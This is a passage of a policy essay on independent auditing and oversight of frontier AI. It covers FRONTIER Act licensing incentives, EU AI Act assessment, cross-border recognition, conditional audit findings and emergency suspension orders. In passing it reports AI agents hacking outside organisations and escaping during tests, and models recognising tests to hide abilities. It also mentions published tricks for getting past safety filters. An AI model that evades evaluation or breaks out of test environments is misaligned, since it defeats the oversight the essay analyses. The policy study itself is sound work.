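The bounty fails because a careful regulator deters bad behaviour and then has nothing to catch. The vigilant incentive pays for deterrence, but it works only if the government finds most of the bad behaviour that regulators miss. If the government found only half of it, a careless regulator would earn 2 × 0.5 = 1 on average, as much as a careful one. Bova and colleagues accept that their approach needs a government that can monitor AI companies well. Their model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, so it may be a poor guide to a market with a few of each.

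The FRONTIER Act's rule resembles the vigilant incentive, since an IVO keeps its business unless it misses a serious problem. The bill also protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so a negligent IVO's main risk is losing its licence. Bova and colleagues would penalise a regulator only for missing what it should have detected. The bill has no such limit, so an IVO could lose its licence over a flaw that no existing test could have found.

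How much this matters depends on how easy flaws are to find. Suppose an IVO's licence is worth $50 million in future profits, and there is a 20% chance each year that its client's model has a serious flaw that later comes to light. A careless IVO catches half of these flaws. Careful work costs an extra $3 million a year:

| | Careless IVO | Careful IVO, flaws easy to find | Careful IVO, flaws hard to find |
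|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flaws it catches | 50% | 90% | 60% |
| Yearly chance of losing its licence | 10% | 2% | 8% |
| Expected loss | $5 million | $1 million | $4 million |
| Extra cost of careful work | $0 | $3 million | $3 million |
| Total | $5 million | $4 million | $7 million |

If careful work finds most flaws, the threat of losing its licence makes careful work worthwhile for the IVO. If careful work finds only a few more flaws than careless work does, the IVO saves money by being careless. It may also stay out of the business, because when flaws are hard to find, even a careful IVO with five such clients and unrelated risks would have a 34% chance of losing its licence each year (1 − 0.92⁵).

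The rule could therefore make IVOs careful about checking a company's records but discourage them from judging whether a model hides its abilities. This discouragement is more likely for frontier AI because models can recognise tests.

An IVO could also protect itself by reporting every weakness it can imagine and recommending a correction for each. If something then went wrong, it could show that it had warned the developer. Developers would soon stop taking such long lists seriously. The official could discourage this practice by making IVOs rank the problems and say which ones make the model unacceptable.

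A shortage of IVOs would also weaken the threat of revocation. If only three had licences and one assessed half the developers, revoking its licence would leave those developers without an assessor. The bill requires the official to revoke a licence after finding that a verified model was unsafe, but an official who feared the disruption could avoid making that finding.

A better test would be whether a competent IVO would have found the flaw with the methods available at the time. The official could check this by giving a second team the same model and evidence without telling it about the flaw. If the second team found the flaw, the IVO would be fined or suspended, or would lose its licence if the failure was gross or repeated. The second assessment would make this more expensive than automatic revocation, and an IVO could sometimes escape blame because everyone's methods were equally bad.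 But smaller penalties are easier to impose when there are few IVOs, and a careful IVO would have less reason to avoid the hardest assessments.

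## Europe's conformity assessment and recognition across borders

The European Union's AI Act already uses outside assessors for AI, though most of them will never examine a frontier developer. The Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025), and only the rules for systems lead to a certificate.

Suppose a software company wants to sell a tool that ranks job applicants and runs on a frontier model. Recruitment is on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so the company must first show that the tool meets the legal requirements, a procedure called conformity assessment. The model's developer has separate duties to evaluate the model and reduce its "systemic risk", meaning the risk that it causes large-scale harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon.

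| | High-risk system | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Example | The tool that ranks applicants | The model it runs on |
| Who checks it | Usually the provider, sometimes a notified body | The developer, often with outside evaluators |
| Result | A CE mark, plus a certificate if a notified body took part | A report to the European Commission |
| Rules apply from | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

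### When a notified body takes part

The AI Act's high-risk list includes uses in hiring, education, credit, policing, migration and the courts. For nearly all of them, the provider (the company that sells the system under its own name) does the conformity assessment itself. It checks its own quality management and technical documents, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. The act's preamble gives certifiers' limited experience with such systems as the reason, and describes self-assessment as an initial phase.

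An outsider has to take part in two situations. Some products, such as many medical devices, already need a notified body's certificate, and the same body will check the AI requirements too. For biometric systems, such as facial recognition, the provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied the official European standards. Otherwise it needs a notified body, and the process runs like this:

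1. A certifier applies to an authority in its own member state and shows that it is competent, insured and independent. If the authority approves, it notifies the Commission and the other member states, which can object.
2. The provider chooses a notified body from anywhere in the EU. The body examines the provider's quality management and technical file, and can run its own tests if the provider's are unconvincing. It can inspect the trained model itself only as a last resort.
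3. If the system passes, the body issues a certificate for up to four years.
4. The provider signs its declaration and adds the CE mark with the body's identification number.
5. The body returns for periodic audits, and national authorities can check systems already on sale.

(Police and immigration systems are an exception to the second step, because a public authority acts as the notified body.)

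A certificate from a Portuguese body is valid in Finland, so the EU is itself a large recognition arrangement. Providers can therefore look for the most lenient body across 27 countries. This makes the system heavily dependent on the national authorities that supervise these bodies, as the medical-device scandals showed.

### Harmonised standards and the delay

Much of the act is too general to test directly. For example, it requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Commission has asked the European standards organisations to write detailed standards. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must assume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it doesn't. A provider may use another method but has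 to justify it.

EN 18286, on quality management, is the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced its listing on 19 October 2026. The standard gives a presumption of conformity for quality management only, so the provider of a facial recognition system would have to prove the system's accuracy some other way. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity.

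The standards organisations missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the EU then postponed the high-risk rules. The delay was partly meant to give companies the standards before they had to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Cooley notes, six days before the main high-risk rules would have started.

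| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as the recruitment tool | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Built into products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay is defensible because, without standards, notified bodies would have had to invent their own criteria for passing a system. But systems already on sale when the rules start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so the delay also gives providers 16 more months to put stand-alone systems on the market before the new rules apply.

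A presumption of conformity gives a standard some of the force of law, although unelected committees write the standards and company employees hold many of the seats. In November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

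### What the code of practice asks of frontier developers

The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American bills. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The act doesn't explicitly require an outside evaluator, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, does. Independent experts wrote the code for the Commission. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the act.

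Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate each model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. There are two exceptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or was on sale before the code came out.
- The developer looked for evaluators early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and couldn't find any who were qualified.

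The exception for similar models makes sense for a smaller version of a model that outsiders have already examined. To use it, the developer must show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher on relevant tests of dangerous abilities. But if the new model is better at recognising when it is being tested, a low score is weak evidence that it is safe.

The exception for a failed search is more worrying, because good evaluators may turn down a developer that offers little time and poor access. The code does make the exception less attractive, since the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must also explain the missing evaluation in its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

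After release, signatories also give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with minimal safeguards. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, which gives those evaluators a limited contractual safe harbour.

The Commission's first list of signatories to the code, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

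The code lets developers choose and pay their own evaluators, so much depends on who counts as qualified and independent. In July 2026 the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a plan to score evaluators on both qualities. The experts supported the plan but had concerns, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The criteria include expertise in the particular risk being evaluated and freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Published scores could work as a mild form of licensing. A developer could still hire a low-scoring evaluator, but the AI Office would have a reason to discount the results.

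The Office is also looking at evaluators who work inside a company for long periods, as METR's team does at Anthropic. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites proposals for a workshop in January 2027 on what these evaluators should see, what they may publish and who should grade them. It cites the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, as an example. The letter asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and have no other significant business with the developer. OpenAI's terms for the Hugging Face inquiry let it limit the excerpts METR could publish, so they would probably not have met the condition on editorial control.

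### The Commission's power to evaluate models

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model itself instead of relying on evaluators chosen by the developer. It can do this to judge compliance when the developer's information isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from its scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts to do the work, and can demand access to the model through its programming interface or by other means, including source code. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

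So far the Commission has mostly asked for information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests cover security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their agents hacked outside organisations during tests. Both had already volunteered documents, but the Office reportedly found the documents insufficient.

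Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies. These steps are not model evaluations, but they could lead to one because inadequate answers are one of the legal grounds for conducting an evaluation.

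The Commission may have trouble applying the AI Act to these incidents, since the act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think this exemption covers the tests in which the agents escaped. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. For OpenAI, the answer may depend on which model a court considers. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of an unreleased research model, and the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial one. If the exemption covers the research model, European law has a serious gap, because the most dangerous models may be unreleased. The FRONTIER Act would avoid this gap because its assessments cover internal models.

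### Why a developer wants one assessment

A developer that sells in ten countries would rather not go through ten audits. Leaks are a bigger worry than the cost, as with separate audits by American states.

Suppose an audit costs $1 million, catches half of all serious flaws and has a 1% chance of leaking something dangerous. If the auditors' mistakes are unrelated, the totals are:

| Separate audits | Cost | Chance that all of them miss a flaw | Chance of at least one leak |
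|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | 50% | 1% |
| 3 | $3 million | 12.5% | 3% |
| 10 | $10 million | 0.1% | 10% |

The numbers are invented, and the third column is too optimistic if the same model can fool every team. In that case, each later audit adds less safety but still increases the risk of a leak. It might be sensible for two or three countries to examine a model thoroughly and for the others to accept their findings.

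Governments can recognise foreign assessments in two ways. They can accept that another country's rules are as good as their own, which is politically difficult, or they can let foreign assessors check products against the importing country's rules. The AI Act allows the second approach by letting assessors from countries that have an agreement with the EU act as notified bodies.

Mutual recognition agreements are hard to make work. The EU and the United States signed one in 1998 covering several kinds of product, but its part on electrical safety never worked properly, largely because OSHA still wanted to vet European laboratories under its own programme. Agreeing on who may assess frontier AI will probably be harder for them than agreeing on who may test electrical products.

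### Lessons from the Common Criteria

Computer security has a more successful arrangement. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. In the 1990s they replaced separate American, Canadian and European criteria, under which a company might have to get the same product evaluated several times.

The manufacturer first writes a "security target", which lists what the product protects, against which threats and under what assumptions. An approved laboratory checks these claims. A certification body, usually part of the government, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. There are seven evaluation assurance levels, or EALs, of which four give the general idea:

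| Level | Roughly what the evaluator does |
|---|---|
| EAL1 | Tests whether the security functions work as described |
| EAL2 | Also reviews the basic design and looks for known weaknesses |
| EAL4 | Also examines the detailed design and source code |
| EAL7 | Also checks a mathematical proof about the design |

Like the AI Assurance Levels, the Common Criteria's Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs) indicate how thoroughly an evaluator checked a product's security claims. A product with modest claims and an EAL4 certificate can be less secure than one with ambitious claims and an EAL2 certificate.

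More than 30 countries recognise the certificates. Some also issue them, while the rest only accept them, which suits countries without their own laboratories. The issuing countries periodically examine one another's certification bodies, and any member can make an exception for national security.

Recognition originally covered certificates up to EAL4. In 2014 the members lowered the limit to EAL2 for most certificates, but still allowed up to EAL4 if the evaluation followed a detailed specification for that type of product, written by experts from several countries. Deep evaluations depend more on the laboratory's judgement, so a foreign government has more reason to doubt them. This is a problem for AI because AAL-1 audits would be the easiest to recognise but are the least informative. A shared specification for testing whether a model helps with biological weapons, for example, could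 let countries recognise deeper evaluations of that question.

The evaluations are also slow. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2006 that evaluations at levels EAL2 to EAL4 took from a few months to two years and typically cost between about $100,000 and several hundred thousand dollars. For a frontier developer, the delay would be a bigger problem than the price.

Critics have long complained that Common Criteria evaluations put too much weight on paperwork. Manufacturers write large amounts of documentation for the evaluation, and at the lower levels the laboratory spends much of its time reading it. Microsoft's Windows 2000 got an EAL4 certificate in 2002 and still needed a steady stream of security fixes. The certificate was accurate, but it was based on a specification written for well-managed users who weren't hostile. Those conditions don't hold on the internet, and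 the label "EAL4" doesn't show that the certificate depends on them.

The criticism is less fair for some products, such as smart cards, whose evaluators attack the chips with lasers and measure their power use. Even so, a mistake in one evaluation affects every country that relies on it. In 2017, researchers found that Infineon, a widely used chip maker, had supplied certified chips with software that produced weak encryption keys. The flaw had gone unnoticed for about five years, and Estonia had to deal with it on roughly 750,000 identity cards.

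### What exists for AI

No country is yet bound to accept another's audit of a frontier developer, though management certificates such as ISO/IEC 42001 are fairly well accepted abroad because accreditation bodies recognise one another. Governments have instead begun to agree on how to run tests, through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. When it was renamed, its focus narrowed to measurement and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

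The network has held three joint testing exercises. In the third, Singapore led tests of whether AI agents leak sensitive information or assist fraud, and Britain led tests of hacking. The UK AI Security Institute says the aim was to align testing methods, not to reach a shared verdict on any model. The United States was the only member not listed as a participant.

In July 2026 NAAIMES finished its first guidance for third-party evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Some of its advice would make foreign results easier to trust. It advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, score every model's answers in the same way, and compare automatic grades with human ones on a representative sample. Evaluators may also need different prompts for different models, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look less capable than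 it is.

But the guidance covers only existing automated tests, mostly of what a model knows or can do. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, most testing of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and how to interpret results. Two countries could follow it exactly, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is safe to release. The members plan to work on agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

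On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, to be agreed during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. One of its four principles is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. The others concern human control, openness about risks and incidents, and public benefit. The UK AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

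The proposal doesn't yet specify who the experts would be, what access they would get or whether one country would have to accept another's findings. Britain also plans to seek this agreement before it passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Without such a law, Britain has little to offer in exchange for recognition, since foreign developers don't currently need a British audit.

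The G20 includes China, which belongs to neither the AI network nor the Common Criteria arrangement. American and Chinese officials are unlikely to let each other's auditors read the internal records of their leading developers. They might more easily accept a common report format and shared tests that each country runs on its own models, with a third country repeating a sample of the tests. Each government would still have to decide whether to believe the other's results, but it would know how the other had tested its models.

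## How long a finding holds and what follows from a bad one

An audit's findings describe a company at one moment. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding about an AI developer can become misleading within days or weeks. The developer may retrain the model, connect it to new tools or loosen a filter that annoyed customers. Customers may start using a writing assistant to run laboratory equipment. A finding can become wrong even if the company changes nothing, for example when an outsider publishes a new way around the model's safeguards.

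### Findings that state their conditions

Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safeguard settings and how customers access the model. If a condition fails, the finding would automatically lose its status until the auditor reviews the change. Other fields have similar rules. A company certified for information security must keep its controls working all the time, and an aviation firm that no longer meets the requirements after a reorganisation must apply to amend its approval.

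Auditors would learn about changes from regular reviews, extra reviews after releases and serious incidents, and monitoring software, which would also check for shifts in how people use the product.

Suppose an auditor finds in January that a model with its safeguards on doesn't give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. The finding lasts a year as long as the company doesn't retrain the model, the model has no tools, customers can't fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), and its filter blocks at least 98% of dangerous test questions.

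| Month | What happens | What happens to the finding |
|---|---|---|
| February | The company redesigns the chat window | It holds, because no condition depends on the window |
| April | The company gives the model a web browser | It lapses for three weeks while the auditor repeats the tests with the browser |
| June | Engineers loosen the filter after biology students complain, and it now blocks only 97% | It lapses for four days, until the company restores the old setting |
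| August | The company lets customers fine-tune the model | It holds for the ordinary model but not for fine-tuned versions |
| October | A stranger publishes a trick that gets past the filter | It lapses until the company fixes the filter and the auditor tests it again |
| November | The company releases a new model | It still covers the old model, but the new one needs its own audit |

A hospital that read an ordinary audit report from January could not know about any of this. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body run a public website showing each company's lead auditor, the latest audit conclusions and any important changes.

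Software would easily catch June's change. Suppose it sends the model 1,000 new test questions a day and raises an alarm if the filter misses more than 20. When the filter blocks 99%, it misses about 10 a day, and a false alarm happens about once every two years. When it blocks 97%, it misses about 30 a day, and the alarm has roughly a 97% chance of sounding on the first day.

A narrow gap is much harder to catch. Suppose an update makes the filter miss every question about one particular toxin, which comes up in 5 of every 1,000 tests. The filter then misses about 15 test questions a day in total, and the daily chance of an alarm is only about 8%, so the first alarm would take 12 days on average. The overall catch rate of 98.5% would still satisfy the condition, although anyone who knew about the gap could use it every time. Conditions should therefore set a minimum catch rate for each dangerous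 topic as well as an average.

### Which changes matter

If a developer makes 50 changes a year and each one triggers a two-week review, the reviews add up to 100 weeks of work. Auditors would soon start approving changes without properly checking them. Financial auditors have thresholds for which errors are large enough to matter, but AI auditors don't yet have an equivalent for deciding which changes need a review.

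Small changes can also add up. Ten updates that each make a model 3% better at a dangerous task make it 34% better in total, yet none of them would trigger a rule that applies only to changes of 10% or more. Comparing each version with the last one the auditor examined, rather than the one just before it, would solve this.

The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act leaves a Commerce Department official to define a "substantial modification". An IVO would also have to act on new information, even if the model hadn't changed. It would have to tell the government and the developer within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid. The seven days start only when the IVO makes that decision, so it could take months to decide without missing the deadline. The government could speed up the process by ordering an extra assessment after an incident or a major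 change.

### From a correction to a suspension

A bad finding can have consequences ranging from a request to a shutdown:

| Step | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | The auditor recommends a fix and checks it | The company may refuse |
| Publication | Customers and journalists can read the finding | The company may redact the details that matter |
| Withdrawal of a certificate | The company can no longer claim to meet the standard | It has little effect if nobody asks for the certificate |
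| Report to the government | Officials learn what the public can't | They may have no power to act |
| Court order | A judge makes the company fix the problem or stop | The case may take too long |
| Suspension | The government stops some or all use of the model | It hurts customers who were doing nothing dangerous |

Most problems belong near the top of the table. June's filter change needed only a correction, which the company made in four days. Suspension makes sense when a model could cause irreversible harm before anyone can correct it or persuade a judge to act. A suspension can also be partial. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order could apply to particular users, purposes or channels, so the government could stop customers from fine-tuning the model in the example but leave the chat service running.

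Even a complete suspension can't retrieve a stolen or downloaded copy of the model.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Representative Lori Trahan released an updated FRONTIER Act in November. The update adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains more powerful successors without human help. The procedure in the original July text depends on how urgent the danger is.

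After an ordinary bad finding, the developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do. The IVO then has seven days to judge whether that is enough, and the government receives the IVO's opinion within 30 days of the original report. The bill doesn't directly require the developer to make corrections, but leaves the official to write rules on when they are compulsory. Its fines for this part of the process cover missing reports and refused access, but not failure to fix a danger. Unless the official's rules say otherwise, a developer could honestly reply that it plans to do nothing and not be fined for that.

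If the IVO decides that the model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. For example:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO decides that the risk is imminent |
| 3 | Deadline for the IVO to refer the matter to the secretary |
| 5 | The secretary issues a provisional order |
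| 15 | Deadline for the developer to request a hearing |
| 45 | Deadline for the secretary's decision, if the developer made its request on day 15 |
| 48 | The secretary issues a final order, two days before the provisional one would have lapsed |
| 138 | The final order lapses unless the secretary renews it |

A provisional order lasts at most 45 days and needs only a preliminary judgement. The secretary must normally warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this if the danger is too urgent. A final order lasts 90 days and needs a written finding, and each renewal needs a new finding. At the hearing, the secretary must show the developer the evidence and justify the order. The secretary, or someone the secretary appoints, also runs the hearing, so the hearing is a weak check.

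The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must handle the case quickly. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. Courts can't review a provisional order until a final one exists, except to hear claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. The secretary could therefore stop a model for 45 days and let the order lapse without a judge examining the facts. The secretary couldn't repeat this without materially different facts, but 45 days without sales could badly hurt a company.

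The bill also defines "imminent" poorly. An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material chance of a disaster. A model with a modest chance of causing a disaster in five years arguably poses a present risk, and so an imminent one. Congress could fix this by requiring the disaster itself to be close.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day per violation. A company earning $50 million a day from a model could pay one such fine daily and still keep $40 million a day. The criminal penalty would probably deter its executives more, since anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would also cover models built from the suspended one or trained largely on its outputs, so the developer couldn't avoid the order by releasing a slightly altered copy.

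### Who could stop a model under the other proposals

| Proposal | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | A court, if an attorney general asks |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | The developer |
| Anthropic's framework, June | A government agency, or a court at its request |
| FRONTIER Act, July | The commerce secretary, with later review by a court |
| Amodei's plan, November | The government |

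According to Fathom, under the Great American AI Act draft, an IVO would alert the federal attorney general and those of participating states, who could ask a court for an order. Fathom liked this arrangement because it gave the government no veto of its own. The FRONTIER Act instead lets the commerce secretary act before any court does.

OpenAI's blueprint gives the government the least power. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, reproduces and critiques it. The most capable models would need an evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, before release. CAISI could recommend precautions but not block the release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, even because it lacked staff, the developer could release the model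 without penalty.

Anthropic (2026) wants some way to block or deter the release of dangerous models, but its framework offers options rather than a single design. An agency could act if a required report or evaluation was missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court and forbid it to act on its own opinion of the risk. Under the second limit, the agency could do little about a danger that a qualified but lenient evaluator had missed.

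On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, puts the proposed legal wait at 60 to 90 days and the wait Anthropic has adopted voluntarily at 14 days.

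The wait would apply even without a bad finding, and it would give auditors time to check for problems. An AAL-1 audit takes a few weeks or months, so 14 days is too short, but 60 to 90 days could be enough. Even 90 days might be too short for an AAL-2 audit.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposal was received coolly outside Anthropic. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) notes that any bill would have to survive a veto from a president whose administration wants light regulation.

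### Delay and political misuse

Delay can make people less safe as well as poorer. A model that finds security flaws could help hospitals fix their computers, and each week of delay gives attackers more time. This is a good reason for deadlines, but a missed deadline doesn't have to mean automatic approval. Khan suggests a short, fixed extension instead, because OpenAI's automatic approval rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest.

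Other critics think the proposed delays are much too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, and probably an agreement with China. If that is right, a 90-day order would give auditors time to study one model but wouldn't be enough to make the overall risk very small.

Political misuse is a serious worry because the US government has already stopped a model without any of these procedures. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released that week. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, saying it had no other way to comply (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use*, 2026). The government acted after learning of a way round Fable 5's safeguards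 (Insurance Journal, *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley*, 2026). That may have been a real danger, but Anthropic was also in a growing dispute with the administration, and Martin saw the order as escalating it (*Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, 2026). Outsiders couldn't easily tell how much each reason mattered.

The FRONTIER Act would help by making its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. They would have to give reasons and send every order to Congress within three days. But an official could avoid the procedure by citing another reason, such as export control.

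Anthropic's framework handles provisional orders better. The government could act at once in an emergency, but the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Judges already rule on urgent restraining orders within days, so a period of two weeks might be enough.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. Leading AI developers could do this by helping to write rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that in October David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked a bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill treated models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, and Sacks predicted that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

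Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed computing threshold covers smaller companies every year. But Anthropic's June framework covers only companies that also have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending. Few start-ups come near either figure, so a bill that kept this second test would mostly avoid the problem.

Some supporters of regulation share this worry. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Khan expects the companies' influence to come mainly through the tests. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would write its methods with the developers, and whoever defines a test largely decides what counts as dangerous. Publishing the methods and having outsiders check them would reduce this influence, though the government would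 still need the companies' expertise.

### Audits that only reassure

An audit with no consequences could be worse than no audit, because a developer could advertise a good result and ignore a bad one, while customers became less careful because somebody was checking. Khan writes that "detection without a defined consequence does not bind." OpenAI's blueprint preserves developers' liability for severe harm, but Khan points out that liability after a catastrophe doesn't undo the catastrophe.

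If a bad finding had harsh consequences, such as costing a developer $2 billion in sales, the developer would press the auditor hard to soften it, and an auditor with doubts might keep quiet. It helps to have one body report the danger and another decide what to do about it, as the FRONTIER Act does with the IVO and the secretary.

A measure between a recommendation and a shutdown would also help, and the FRONTIER Act mostly lacks one. Anthropic's ban on further releases would be such a measure. For instance, a developer that left a serious problem unfixed for 60 days could keep serving its existing customers but couldn't release its next model. A company racing its rivals would then have a strong reason to fix the problem, and an auditor could report it without shutting down software that hospitals use.

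## How governments create demand: buying rules, insurance and liability

These consequences follow only if someone commissions an audit, and in most places developers don't have to. A rigorous audit may not be worth its price to the developer, even if it greatly benefits everyone else.

Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of a serious flaw that would cost other people $200 million. A good audit report would bring the developer $3 million of extra profit from cautious customers. A bad one would delay the release and cost the developer $40 million. A rigorous audit always finds the flaw if it is there, and a shallow one finds it one time in five:

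| | Shallow audit | Rigorous audit |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $0.3 million | $1 million |
| Chance of a bad report | 2% | 10% |
| Expected gain from a good report | $2.9 million | $2.7 million |
| Expected loss from a bad report | $0.8 million | $4 million |
| Overall result for the developer | $1.8 million gain | $2.3 million loss |
| Expected harm to others that it prevents | $4 million | $20 million |

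The developer buys the shallow audit. The numbers are invented. Even an honest developer would make this choice if customers couldn't tell the two audits apart and other people bore most of the harm. Brundage and colleagues expect customers to create some demand for audits but doubt that it will be enough, partly because some developers hardly depend on business customers. They cite Safe Superintelligence, which doesn't prioritize releasing products.

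Governments can change these payoffs without requiring audits. Suppose a public contract worth $10 million in profit is open only to developers that pass a rigorous audit. The developer's expected $2.3 million loss from a rigorous audit then becomes an expected $6.7 million gain. But if the contract requires only "an independent audit", the developer does better with a shallow one, which now brings in about $11.6 million.

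### The Pentagon's certificate for its suppliers

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is a large American attempt to make a certificate a condition of sale. It covers how the Pentagon's roughly 200,000 suppliers protect sensitive information on their computers. The security requirements date from 2016, but the Pentagon mostly took suppliers' word that they met them. In 2019 its inspector general found that suppliers applied them inconsistently. The Pentagon created CMMC the next year and simplified it in 2024, as GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) recounts. The programme has three levels:

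| Level | Information the supplier holds | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The supplier, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive but unclassified information | 110 | A private assessor every three years if the information relates to defence, otherwise the supplier |
| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | 134 | Pentagon staff, every three years |

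The accreditation body is a non-profit called The Cyber AB, which works under a contract that costs the Pentagon nothing. It authorises the private firms that do the Level 2 assessments. Before a firm can assess others, Pentagon staff assess its own security against the same 110 requirements. The supplier chooses and pays its assessor, so CMMC has the usual conflict of interest.

The Pentagon planned to add the requirements to contracts in phases over three years. Phase I began on 10 November 2025 and relied on self-assessment. Phase II, due on 10 November 2026, would have required certificates from private assessors more widely. Assessors therefore had some time to train staff, and an incentive to do so because contractors would have to hire them.

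The supply did grow. The figures below come from GAO, from Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a chronology by a company that sells compliance software, and from The Cyber AB (2026) itself:

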